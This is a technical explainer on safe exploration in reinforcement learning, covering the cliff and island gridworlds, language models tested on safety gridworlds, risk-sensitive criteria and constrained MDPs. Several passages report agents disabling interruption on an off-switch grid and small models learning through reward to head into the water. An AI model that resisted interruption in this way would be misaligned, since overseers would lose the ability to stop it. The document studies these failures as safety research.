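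The exploration that the theorem requires would eventually destroy the agent. Suppose the step down from one edge cell is fatal and the agent explores at a rate of c/n on its n-th visit to that cell, with c close to 1. Counting only random steps, its chance of surviving is about 26% after 100 visits and 2.6% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If exploration decayed faster, the agent could have a nonzero chance of surviving indefinitely, but the theorem would no longer apply.

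If an agent keeps exploring, even perfect on-policy caution only postpones its first fall. With ε = 0.1, an agent has a 2.6% risk of falling as it leaves the start cell. Following the edge adds about 22%, while taking the higher route adds about 0.7%. On average, an agent that follows the edge therefore first falls in about the fourth episode, and one that takes the higher route in about the 30th. If a fall is fatal, the cautious agent lasts about seven times as long, which may be worth a lot, but its random steps still kill it eventually. The comparison also assumes that the cautious agent already knows to take the higher route, which a new SARSA agent could learn only by falling.

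Experiments on the standard cliff hide the problem of permanent harm by putting the agent back at the start after a fall. Ending the episode has the same effect, because the next one begins with an undamaged agent. Exploration methods also rely on recovery being possible. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other allows an algorithm to explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. If some falls are permanent, those states include ones the agent can't return from. Finding the best exploration policy that guarantees a way back is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so the paper's algorithm searches a smaller set of safe policies and may miss the best one.

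*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) objects that much of the field "assumes away the problem" in this way. The paper considers agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It shows that, under the paper's assumptions, an agent guaranteed to act as well as possible in the long run in any of these environments ends up destroyed or incapacitated. This partly justifies the usual assumption, since a learner's prospects are so bleak without it, but it also makes results that depend on the assumption less relevant to the real world. The paper instead proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions for it. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

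### When an agent can get a warning first

Some of the agent's experience before the fall is often related to it, although the argument so far assumes that none is. For example, the ground may get rougher towards the edge, or the agent may have slipped somewhere lower.

Suppose the ten cells along the cliff are covered with loose gravel, and crossing each one uses extra energy. The detour takes two more steps, so a penalty of just over 0.2 points per cell is enough to make it the better route. The agent can learn this without ever falling. Q-learning learns it too, because the penalty belongs to the cells and doesn't depend on random moves, so the agent's protection here doesn't come from the update rule.

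On-policy learning does reduce the risk of a first real fall if the agent's own random steps cause harmless accidents it can learn from. For example, the designer could put a rail along the cliff during training, so that an agent that hits it loses P points but stays where it was. At ε = 0.1, an agent on the edge route loses about 10 × 0.025 × P = 0.25P points per pass from hitting the rail. If P is more than about 8, a SARSA agent with accurate values takes the higher route. Q-learning keeps to the edge for any P, since its greedy route never touches the rail. When the designer takes the rail away, the Q-learning agent falls for the first time after about four episodes and the SARSA agent after about 30, as in the comparison above.

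This works only if the harmless accidents happen in the same places as the harmful ones and result from the same kind of random move. The agent also needs enough harmless accidents to change its route before the rail comes down, and it must not reduce its exploration so far by then that the edge becomes attractive again. An agent gets no benefit if the first hazard it meets is at full strength.

An agent that generalises can use what it learns about danger in one place to avoid danger in another. A lookup table doesn't generalise, which is why the agent above could fall separately from all eleven cells that border the cliff. If it instead recorded values by distance from the nearest drop, it could learn about all of them from a single fall. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* discusses an assumption of this type, called local generalisation, under which knowledge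 about one state carries over to similar ones. Similar-looking states have to be about equally dangerous, and the hazard has to look similar to something the agent has already experienced. For example, a robot may learn about ice from a frozen puddle, but it won't learn about live cables that way.

### Island navigation

Leike and colleagues built a grid for testing whether an agent can stay safe from its first episode. A robot on a small island has to reach a goal. The robot isn't waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. As on the whisky grid, the robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

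The agent also receives a number c(s), its distance in horizontal and vertical steps from the nearest water. The side constraint is that c(s) must always be positive, "even during learning". This makes the test less hopeless than Heaven or Hell, because the agent can tell that it is getting closer to the water before it reaches it. But Leike and colleagues list no penalty for entering the water, so an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to treat it as forbidden. The agent loses only the chance of reaching the goal in that episode.

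Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the grid for a million steps each. Rainbow, described earlier, learns off-policy. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns on-policy, adjusting its action probabilities directly and using value estimates to judge how well its actions turned out. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. They write that neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling the side constraint, so "it just gets ignored".

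The threshold of 100 is low for this much exploration. Rainbow's exploration rate fell linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps, giving about 455,000 random actions over the whole run. If only one in a thousand of those had led into the water, the robot would have broken about 455 times, and the test counts even one break as a failure.

The result tells us little about SARSA and Q-learning. A2C and Rainbow differ in much more than the policy they evaluate:

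| | A2C | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Action probabilities and state values | The distribution of returns for each action |
| How it explores | Samples from its own policy, with a bonus for randomness | Picks uniformly at random at rate ε |
| Data for updates | Runs of five new steps | The latest 10,000 transitions, replayed |
| Tuning | Randomness bonus adjusted for some grids | Same settings, except for exploration on the whisky grid |

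A difference in water entries could come from any of these. A2C's instability also led Leike and colleagues to discard the worst quarter of the runs. They describe the SARSA version of Rainbow only for the whisky grid. A useful test would run it on the island too, keep the exploration schedule fixed and report every entry into the water, starting with the first.

Such a test might not show much difference late in training. The shortest route to the goal takes four moves, and a stray step into the water loses about 48 points. At ε = 0.1, the agent loses about 1.2 points on average for each side bordering water on the cells it passes through, so a two-step detour is worthwhile if it avoids two such sides. At ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.12 points per side, and the detour would have to avoid 17 sides, but a four-move route can have at most nine. A SARSA agent with accurate values would therefore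 take the shortest route by the end of Rainbow's schedule, as a Q-learning agent would.

### Too much caution after early accidents

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used the island to study the opposite failure. They added a heavy penalty for entering the water. Each episode used one of four versions of the island, chosen at random, with different starts, goals and shorelines, so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one route. The agent was DQN, the predecessor of the Double DQN used in the Atari tests, and it received an image of the whole grid.

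When its input did not include the distance to the water, DQN explored at first, fell in, and then assigned low values to nearly every state. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out, and rarely reached the goal. With the distance added to its input, DQN gave low values to cells next to the water and higher values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and solved the task.

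This over-caution comes from poor generalisation rather than on-policy caution, since DQN learns off-policy. The network spread the penalty from a few early accidents over the whole island, much as a table filled with −200 makes every untried action look bad. The reward may also have encouraged the hovering. Mani and colleagues describe a reward only at the goal and a penalty only in the water, so an agent that hasn't found the goal does best by hovering clear of the water, which avoids harm only by giving up the task.

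Mani and colleagues also tried resetting the agent so that it explores afresh, the usual remedy for agents that rely too heavily on their early experience. The reset agents had many more accidents and didn't perform much better. Resetting erases what the agent learned from its earlier accidents.

In practice, nobody may be able to supply the distance to danger, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. After each episode, they labelled every state with the number of steps the agent took from there before something went wrong, and the network learned to predict the probability of each number. The agent then received these predictions as part of its input. In one test, a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. The predictions reduced the number of drops during training for all four safe-learning methods in the comparison, and improved their returns:

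| Method | Drops without predictions | Drops with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 |

Reducing accidents from 5,752 to 4,626 is worthwhile when the robot has only dropped a pen and can pick up another, but either number is unacceptable for a harm that must not happen even once. The network learns to recognize danger from accidents, so it can't help prevent the first one.

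Predictions trained only on the current policy's behaviour helped less than predictions trained on a longer record that included recent past policies. Mani and colleagues think this is because the longer record covers more of the state space and changes less between updates. An agent that has become cautious also produces little new data about the places it avoids.

They also point out that distance from harm can be a misleading measure of safety. At the entrance to a long one-way track that ends in disaster, the agent is many steps from harm, so the network rates the state as safe. But the agent can't turn back once it enters, so a warning that appears only near the end of the track comes too late to prevent the disaster.

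### Language models that stay dry without training

Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on the island without training them on it. The prompt contained the grid as text, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves. It didn't explain the goal, the rewards or the water. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps.

| Model | Average score on the island | Average score on the lava grid |
|---|---|---|
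| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.70 | −34.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.98 | −34.12 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.16 | −54.67 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.45 | −6.54 |

Çağatan and Zhao give the maximum on the island as about 45, but reaching the goal in four steps earns 46, and GPT-5-mini scored exactly 46 in every episode for four of its five random seeds. They don't report how often the models entered the water, but the spread of the scores shows that the models almost certainly never did. An episode that ended in the water would score at least 44 points less than a typical one. One such episode in 100 would give a standard deviation above 4, and the largest for any model and seed was 1.73.

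These models avoided the first harm, which neither A2C nor Rainbow could do. They had no experience of the island, but they had been trained on a great deal of text, and the grid marks its cells with familiar letters. On the lava grid, for example, the models recognised L as lava. Their original training data may also have included this well-known set of grids, although Çağatan and Zhao kept the prompt bare to make the set harder to recognise. Either way, the models avoided the harm because of knowledge they already had. The comparison with constraints and shields takes up how to give an agent such knowledge deliberately.

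The last column shows how unreliable this protection can be. The maximum score on the lava grid is about 40, and all four models scored far below it. In one episode, GPT-5-mini correctly identified where the lava was but miscounted its own position, concluded that it had passed the lava and moved straight up into it. Good behaviour can also result from an error. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking didn't resist interruption, but only because it misidentified the interruption cell as an item to collect.

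### Small models that learn to enter the water

The same study also trained smaller models on the island, from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method in which the current model makes several attempts at the same task, and the update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but its other runs didn't do so reliably.

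Çağatan and Zhao concluded from the attempts that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. The reward then reinforced the mistake, because a model that enters the water early receives a penalty for only a few steps, while one that wanders receives it for all 50.

The explanation depends on the water having no penalty of its own, and the scores support this. Before training, the small models averaged between −2 and −8 on the island. A penalty of 50 points would have made such scores impossible for a model that usually ended up in the water, and a model that usually wandered would have scored close to −50. On the lava grid, where the final step into the lava costs 51 points, the same models averaged −52 or lower. A later version of the island, MASA's *Island Navigation*, does include a penalty of 50 points for entering the water. The difference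 matters a lot to an agent that hasn't yet found the goal:

| Version | Water on the second step | Wandering until the time limit | Goal in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | −2 | −100 | 46 |
| Çağatan and Zhao | −2 | −50 | 46 |
| MASA | −51 | −300 | 46 |

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, which makes the trap harder to escape. The study used groups of four attempts. If one attempt ends in the water at −2 and the other three wander and score −50, the average is −38 and the water attempt is 36 points above it. If one of those three reaches the goal instead, the scores are 46, −2, −50 and −50 and the average is −14, so the update still makes entering the water more likely. The water attempt falls below the average only when two of the four attempts reach the goal. With a penalty of 50 points and the same time limit, entering the water would have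 scored about the same as wandering, so training would have done little to favor it.

Çağatan and Zhao tried a variant of GRPO that compares single steps as well as whole attempts, but the models still headed for the water. They attribute the failure to exploration, because when a model rarely reaches the goal, the update has no better behavior to reinforce.

A SARSA agent would have the same incentive. Until it finds the goal, stepping into the water has a target of −1, because the episode ends there. Any other step has a target of −1 plus the value of the next action, which becomes negative as the agent wanders. The water is then the greedy choice wherever the agent can reach it. On-policy valuation makes this worse, because the agent correctly expects to lose more reward through its own aimless steps. Since its caution depends only on reward, the designer has to include a penalty for breaking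 the robot in the reward or impose the constraint separately.

### Learning from one-bit danger signals

An agent can also receive the warning separately from the reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests this with language models on five of the safety gridworlds, though not on the island. The model writes a complete plan of moves, and a program carries it out. The model then gets one bit per step indicating whether the step was dangerous, with no explanation or measure of how bad it was. After three episodes, the model rewrites a short list of rules. It carries only these rules over to the next round, because its network doesn't change.

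In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of danger signals was as follows:

| Grid | Dangerous act | First three episodes | Next six episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Pushing a box where it can't be retrieved | 2 | 0 |
| Off switch | Disabling the interruption | 3 | 0 |
| Absent supervisor | Crossing a forbidden cell | 3 | 0 |
| Boat race | Sailing the wrong way | 0 | 0 |
| Whisky and gold | Drinking the whisky | 3 | 0 |

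On each grid where the agent did anything dangerous, it needed two or three dangerous acts to learn a rule that worked. That is far fewer than the hundred or more times A2C and Rainbow entered the water, though the tasks and agents are too different for a direct comparison. The rules can be specific, such as the model's rule on the side-effects grid that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

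The count of three is partly a result of the set-up. The model could change its rules only after a full round, so on three of the grids it repeated the same mistake in every episode of the first round. If it had revised its rules after each episode, one signal might have been enough. Gallego didn't test this, but a version in which the model was told only whether an episode had contained any danger worked almost as well, and took a round longer on some grids.

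The results varied more across random seeds. Over three seeds, Claude's median number of warnings in the final round was zero on all five grids, but one seed still ended with three on the side-effects grid. On the absent-supervisor grid, the median score by the designers' hidden standard was 25 out of 41, so the model often did not find the safe route to the goal.

Gallego also ran the same procedure without the danger signals, so that the model revised its rules to increase its reward. On the boat race, dangerous steps rose from 0 in the first round to 30 in the second and 45 in the third. On the whisky grid, the reward alone was enough, because drinking lowers it so much. The separate danger signal is therefore most useful where the reward doesn't reflect the harm, which is also where SARSA's caution fails.

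False alarms did limited damage. When half of all safe steps also produced a warning, performance fell by 15% on average, though it fell by 59% on the absent-supervisor grid. Gallego didn't test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm. A model can detect inconsistent warnings by comparing episodes, but it can't detect a danger that never triggered a warning.

As Gallego acknowledges, the rules cover only failures that the agent has already experienced. Like the −100 on the cliff, the signal arrives after the dangerous step. On the side-effects grid, pushing the box into a corner is irreversible, because the agent can't pull it back out. The model did this twice before it had a rule against it, and could repeat the mistake only because each new episode returned the box to its original place.

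## Comparison with risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

SARSA gives a fall only as much weight as its probability times its penalty. A designer who would accept a lower average return for fewer disasters needs an agent that gives falls more weight. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes the agent's objective so that bad outcomes lower an action's value by more than they lower its average return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats this approach as an alternative to explicit safety constraints.

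### Four ways of weighting bad outcomes

The most pessimistic criterion is the worst case, the lowest return that has any chance of occurring, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a certain one.

Exponential utility takes every outcome into account. If R is the total reward of one run, the agent maximises

J_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where a negative β makes it risk-averse. Suppose a gamble returns 0 or −100 with equal probability. Its expected return is −50, but at β = −0.01 its exponential utility is about −62. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, show that for β close to zero the formula is approximately E[R] + (β/2) Var(R), so a slightly risk-averse agent in effect pays a penalty for variance.

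Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst given fraction f of returns:

CVaR_f = the maximum over t of { t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / f }

The best choice of t is the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest. If a gamble loses 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, half of the worst 20% of outcomes are losses, so its CVaR at f = 0.2 is −50. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses CVaR because it distinguishes between outcomes in the tail. The boundary value itself, called value at risk, does not depend on how bad those outcomes are. For example, on the edge of the cliff grid at ε = 0.001, the agent falls in fewer than 0.3% of episodes, so the boundary of the worst 1% is the return of an episode without a fall, however large the penalty.

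A fourth approach, from 2002, leaves the returns alone and changes the learning rule. The gap between the target and the old estimate is a surprise, and the agent learns more from bad surprises than from good ones:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η (1 − ρ) × surprise, if the surprise is positive

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η (1 + ρ) × surprise, if it is negative

With ρ = 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones. In the earlier example of moving right from cell 4 at ε = 0.1, ordinary SARSA's targets average −9.46, so moving right still looks better than moving up, at −10. With this weighting, the estimate for moving right settles at about −12, so the agent leaves the edge. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* generalises this rule by applying a utility function to the surprise, and finds that this in effect distorts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

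### Where each method puts its pessimism

Littman's work on generalised Markov decision processes gives a common form for these methods. The value of an action combines a summary over the next states that may follow with a summary over the actions available there:

Q(s,a) = summary over s′ of { r + γ × summary over b of Q(s′,b) }

| Method | Summary over next states | Summary over next actions |
|---|---|---|
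| Q-learning | Average | Best |
| SARSA | Average | Average under the behaviour policy |
| Worst-case Q-learning | Worst | Best |
| Q-learning with CVaR at each step | Mean of the worst fraction f | Best |
| Q-learning with exponential utility at each step | Exponential average | Best |
| Expected SARSA with a fixed κ | Average | Part average, part worst |

The equation has exactly one solution if the discount factor is below 1 and neither summary can enlarge the difference between two sets of values. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove this for exponential utility.

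The three risk-sensitive versions of Q-learning give extra weight to bad outcomes from the environment but assume that the agent will then act perfectly. SARSA is risk-neutral about the environment but accounts for the agent's own errors. Applying the risk criterion to SARSA's target accounts for both bad outcomes and the agent's errors, as in the example with ρ = 0.5.

The table covers only methods that apply the criterion afresh at each step, not those that apply it once to the return of the whole run. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that CVaR of the whole return has no step-by-step equation in the original states. The usual remedy is to add a continuous variable to the state, which makes the problem larger. Some tasks don't need the extra variable. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic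 Risk Measures* (2025) uses a cliff grid where the agent receives reward only on reaching certain states, and the best policy for CVaR in that grid depends only on the current cell.

Applying CVaR at each step is simpler, but the pessimism compounds from step to step. At f = 1%, the criterion can multiply the probability of the worst next state by 100. If the criterion also covers the agent's random moves, a stray step with a probability of 0.125% is treated as having a probability of 12.5%. Over ten edge cells, the agent would value the route as if it fell on about three in four passes, when it would actually fall on about one in 80.

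*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which this changes the decision. The agent starts in the top left corner of a small grid, where it can slip at random. Leaving on the right earns 3 points, leaving on the left counts as quitting and loses 2, and falling into a lava pit loses 15. When f = 0.18 is applied to the whole run, the best policy is to head for the goal from every cell. When the agent applies the same f at every step, on top of its risk evaluations for later steps, it quits at the start.

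### The cliff grid at ε = 0.005

At an exploration rate of 0.005, just below SARSA's break-even rate, the criteria rank the two routes differently. The figures below come from applying each criterion to the return of a whole episode, including the agent's random moves and the risk at the start cell.

| Criterion | Edge route | One row higher |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −14.5 | −15.2 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | −15.7 | −15.3 |
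| Mean of the worst 1% | −122 | −30 |
| Worst case | No lower limit | No lower limit |

An agent on the edge route falls in about 1.4% of episodes, so all of the worst 1% include a fall. Most of these episodes score about −120, and the few with two falls bring the mean down to −122. On the higher route, the agent falls about once in 800 episodes, nearly always from the start cell. Those falls make up only an eighth of the worst 1%. In the rest, the agent wasted two steps and scored −17.

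SARSA would therefore take the route along the edge, and an agent that maximises the mean of its worst 1% of returns (CVaR) would take the higher route. Over 10,000 episodes, the first would fall about 139 times and the second about 13 times. CVaR favours the higher route for any fraction up to about two thirds. The exponential criterion also favours it, though only by 0.4 points.

The worst case is the same for every route here, so it does not help in choosing between them. Any positive exploration rate leaves some chance that the agent will repeatedly step off the cliff from the start cell.

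Risk aversion about the agent's own random moves also fades as exploration decays. The CVaR agent returns to the edge when ε drops below about 0.000075, a hundredth of the threshold for SARSA.

### What changes when exploration stops

At ε = 0, the edge route always returns −13 and the higher route always returns −15. Because each route has only one possible return, its mean, worst case, exponential utility and mean of the worst 1% are all equal, so the edge route is better by every criterion. A risk-averse agent therefore has no more reason than SARSA to keep taking the higher route, since a measure of risk in returns matters only when returns vary.

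Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, that the shortest path through the deterministic cliff grid is optimal at every level of risk aversion. Their agent with f = 0.25 nevertheless learned the longer route. Their criterion includes the randomness of the agent's own policy, which is high at first and falls as the agent learns. The agent may therefore have learned the detour early in training, when that randomness still justified it, and kept it afterwards. A SARSA agent can likewise stay too cautious if it stops trying the path along the edge before its estimates reflect its reduced exploration.

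Jonnalagadda and colleagues also found longer routes on the deterministic grid, where the shortest takes 13 steps. These are the average lengths over five random seeds:

| Learner | β = −0.01 | β = 0 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their actor-critic method | 17.0 | 15.45 | 15.0 |
| Q-learning with exponential utility | 20.5 | — | 15.5 |

The risk-averse agents kept farthest from the cliff, but this is not optimal under exponential utility once the agent acts without random moves. With accurate values, Q-learning would then take 13 steps at either risk setting. For the actor-critic method, part of the difference may come from an approximation in its value estimates. According to the paper's analysis, the approximation adds a term for how unpredictable the next state is. At β = −0.01, a step with two equally likely outcomes would give the risk-averse agent a reward bonus of about 69 points,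 while the risk-seeking agent would lose the same amount. This encourages the risk-averse agent to wander and the risk-seeking agent to keep to a fixed route, regardless of the danger. The study reports route lengths but not falls.

Risk-sensitive and risk-neutral agents behave differently again when the environment itself is random. Suppose wind replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one on one step in 200. Returns then vary exactly as they did at ε = 0.005, and the table of criteria applies again, even if the agent never explores. Q-learning takes the route along the edge because its expected return is higher, while an agent that maximises the mean of its worst 1% of returns takes the higher route and continues to do so after exploration ends. This is an advantage over on-policy caution, which lasts only as long as the agent makes errors of its own.

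Several experiments use a cliff of this kind:

- Huang and colleagues made the row above the cliff slippery. The risk-neutral agent still took the shortest path and often failed to reach the goal, while the agent with f = 0.25 went around.
- *Beyond Expectations* (2024) replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones and tuned the task so that the risky and safe routes had similar expected returns. The two learned policies averaged 0.484 and 0.479, but the one trained only on expected return fell more often.
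- In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), a sideways move in the row above the cliff had a 20% chance of sliding over the edge. All three risk-averse learners found the longest, safest route. (An expectile is the value at which weighted good and bad surprises balance, as in the rule with ρ.) The two off-policy learners found it faster than the on-policy one, because they could reuse more of their data.

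Chance has a less artificial source in a medical simulation used by Jonnalagadda and colleagues, who trained agents to give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agents could see the current blood glucose but not when the patient ate. The risk-averse version kept glucose stable. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions gave too much insulin after temporary rises, and a standard risk-neutral method drove glucose down to a fatal level. A risk-averse criterion suits this task much better than it suits the deterministic cliff, because the environment varies widely and the loss is severe.

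### Chance, the agent's own moves, and ignorance

The word "risk" can refer to three kinds of uncertainty, and a method that handles one may miss the others.

| Source | Example | SARSA | Risk-averse Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | Wind pushes the agent off course | Averages over it | Gives bad outcomes extra weight |
| The agent's own random moves | An exploratory step off the edge | Averages over them | Ignores them |
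| The agent's ignorance | A step it has never tried | Makes no allowance | Makes no allowance |

On the deterministic grid, Q-learning's target for moving right from cell 4 is always −8, so once the estimate reaches that value, the temporal-difference error is zero and weighting it has no effect. Even with ρ = 0.99, the agent keeps walking along the edge and falls as often as an ordinary Q-learning agent. Adding risk aversion to Q-learning therefore protects the agent from falls caused by the wind, but not from those caused by its own exploration.

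Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from chance in the environment, such as wind, and epistemic when it comes from the agent's ignorance. More experience reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) uses this distinction to separate risk-sensitive methods, which encode a preference about variable returns in the environment, from its own method, which favours actions that might turn out well over several tries and so encourages the agent to explore what it doesn't know.

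An agent that has never fallen has no bad return to weight more heavily, and the worst 1% of its episodes so far are merely slow. This kind of risk aversion therefore doesn't help prevent the first irreversible harm any more than SARSA does, unless the agent generalises from smaller accidents or has a separate measure of its ignorance. One such measure is the disagreement between several value estimates trained from different starting points, which tends to be small where the agent has plenty of data and larger where it has little.

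A designer can treat that disagreement as a danger, which keeps the agent in familiar places, or as an opportunity, which leads it to explore unfamiliar ones.

### Failures counted during learning

Most of these experiments evaluate agents after training, but *GAINS* (2026) counts safety violations throughout training. Its agent pushes boxes towards goals while a person watches and steps in when necessary. The agent learns a distribution of returns for each action, rather than just a mean, and judges the action by a pessimistic quantile of that distribution. Early in training, pushing a box towards its goal sometimes succeeds but often leads to an intervention or sends the box out of the workspace. The learned returns for that action therefore vary widely, and the agent picks more conservative actions. As it improves, the low end of the distribution rises above 6 and the same action becomes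 acceptable.

This kind of caution works while the agent is learning, when on-policy caution is meant to help. But it depends on the interventions, which give the agent bad returns to learn from while the person can still prevent something worse, much like the rail along the cliff.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reports that its method had zero constraint violations in navigation tasks. No other method in the comparison that builds on PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, achieved this. The method requires long training and careful tuning of two step sizes. It is effective only once the variables that those step sizes control have converged, so an agent that commits no violations after training may have committed many during it.

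### What risk aversion costs

The most predictable drawback is lost reward. At ε = 0.005, an agent has to take the detour about 80 times to avoid one fall, so it loses 160 points in extra steps to save 106. The detour is worthwhile only if a fall is enough worse than its penalty reflects. In that case, the designer could also raise the penalty, and at ε = 0.005 a penalty of about 155 points would be enough to make SARSA take the higher route too.

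Risk aversion can also stop an agent from finding the safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route had a low average cost, but a guard occasionally appeared there and made the cost very high. The long route had a fixed, acceptable cost. A risk-neutral agent took the short route. When the guard was sufficiently rare, the risk-averse agent took neither route and never reached the goal. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route, an error it explored too little to correct.

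An optimistic exploration policy solved this, and the agent found the long route. The policy uses the high end of the agent's estimates for reward and the low end for cost, so the less the agent knows about a route, the more attractive the route becomes. This suits a maze where the agent can be wrong about the cost without serious harm, but at the edge of a real cliff it would make a step look safer because the agent had not tried it.

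Huang and colleagues show how a risk-averse learner can get stuck even with plenty of data. Suppose one option costs 1 point with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and another always costs 0.5. The second is better both on average and in the worst case. But if the agent picks the first option more than one time in eight, the worst 10% of outcomes all cost 1 point. CVaR at f = 0.1 is then the same whether the agent picks the first option 20% of the time or always, so a method that improves the policy in small steps gets no signal to change it. Expected cost, by contrast, falls steadily as the agent picks the first option less often.

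Rare events are also hard to estimate. The simplest version of Huang and colleagues' method learns about the worst outcomes from ordinary experience by multiplying together a weight for each step, and each weight can be as large as 1/f. With f = 0.25, the combined weight over thirteen steps can reach 4¹³, about 67 million. This version's updates diverged on the full cliff grid, with or without slippery ground, and it could learn only on a grid of two rows and four columns. A second version, which estimates how often the agent visits each state under the reweighted probabilities, was stable enough to learn the routes described above.

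Small samples also tend to make risk look too low. In 100 episodes along the edge at ε = 0.005, the agent has a one in four chance of never falling. The worst 1% of a sample without falls is a single episode, probably with a return of about −15, while the true mean of the worst 1% is −122. On the higher route, the worst episode in a sample without falls would return about −17, so the agent would conclude that the edge was better by its risk-averse criterion too. Jonnalagadda and colleagues derive a similar bias for exponential utility with negative β, where an estimate from a limited number of runs is too optimistic on average. The agent can correct these estimates by collecting more episodes, but on the edge route it falls about once in every 72 of them.

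## Comparison with constraints, shields and prior knowledge of danger

A risk-averse agent gives falls more weight than SARSA does, but the designer still has to guess how many falls a given weight will lead to. A designer who knows how many falls are acceptable can set that limit directly and let the agent maximise reward within it. Other methods block dangerous actions, which requires some knowledge of the danger in advance.

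### A limit on expected falls

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit d to the ordinary decision problem. If J(π) is the expected reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose each fall on the cliff grid has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and d = 0.01. A pass begins in the start cell and ends at the goal or in a fall, so the agent may fall on at most one pass in a hundred.

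At ε = 0.1, no route meets this limit. The start cell borders the cliff, and each time the agent acts there it has a 0.025 probability of randomly stepping off. Neither a larger penalty for falling nor a different choice of greedy actions can lower that probability. The designer has to reduce exploration, at least in the start cell. SARSA's update doesn't do this, because it changes which actions are greedy but leaves the exploration rate unchanged.

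The table shows what happens as the designer lowers the rate everywhere, to first order and for a SARSA agent with accurate values.

| Exploration rate | Edge route within the limit? | Higher route within the limit? | SARSA's route | SARSA within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.036 | No | No | Higher | No |
| 0.0075 to 0.036 | No | Yes | Higher | Yes |
| 0.0036 to 0.0075 | No | Yes | Edge | No |
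| Below 0.0036 | Yes | Yes | Edge | Yes |

In the third row, one route is safe enough to meet the limit, but SARSA doesn't take it. At rates just below 0.0075, it falls on about 2.1% of passes, twice the limit, because saving two steps adds more to its return than the extra falls subtract. SARSA meets the limit only at rates where its trade-off between steps and falls happens to favour a safe enough route.

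### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during learning. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

where the multiplier λ acts as an extra penalty for each fall. After each round of learning, the algorithm compares the agent's cost with the limit and updates the multiplier with a step size h:

λ ← max(0, λ + h [J_C(π) − d])

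An example is the cliff grid at ε = 0.005, with the usual 100-point penalty still in the reward, λ starting at 0 and h = 1,000. The agent begins on the edge route, where it falls on 1.39% of passes, so each update adds 3.9 points to the penalty. It breaks the limit for about 15 updates, until the total penalty reaches about 155 points and the higher route becomes better.

On the higher route the agent falls on only 0.13% of passes, so the next update lowers the penalty by 8.7 points and the agent goes back to the edge. It keeps alternating, spending about 69% of its rounds on the edge, and averages one fall per hundred passes. A policy that chose between the two routes at random in these proportions would meet the limit exactly. The best policy in a constrained problem is often a random mixture like this, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that isn't random.

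At ε = 0.1, the method never settles. Even on the higher route, the agent falls on about 3.3% of passes, so the agent stays over the limit and the multiplier rises by 23 points with every update.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the Lagrangian method is guaranteed to meet the limit only once it has converged. Their algorithm, CPO, is designed to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it.

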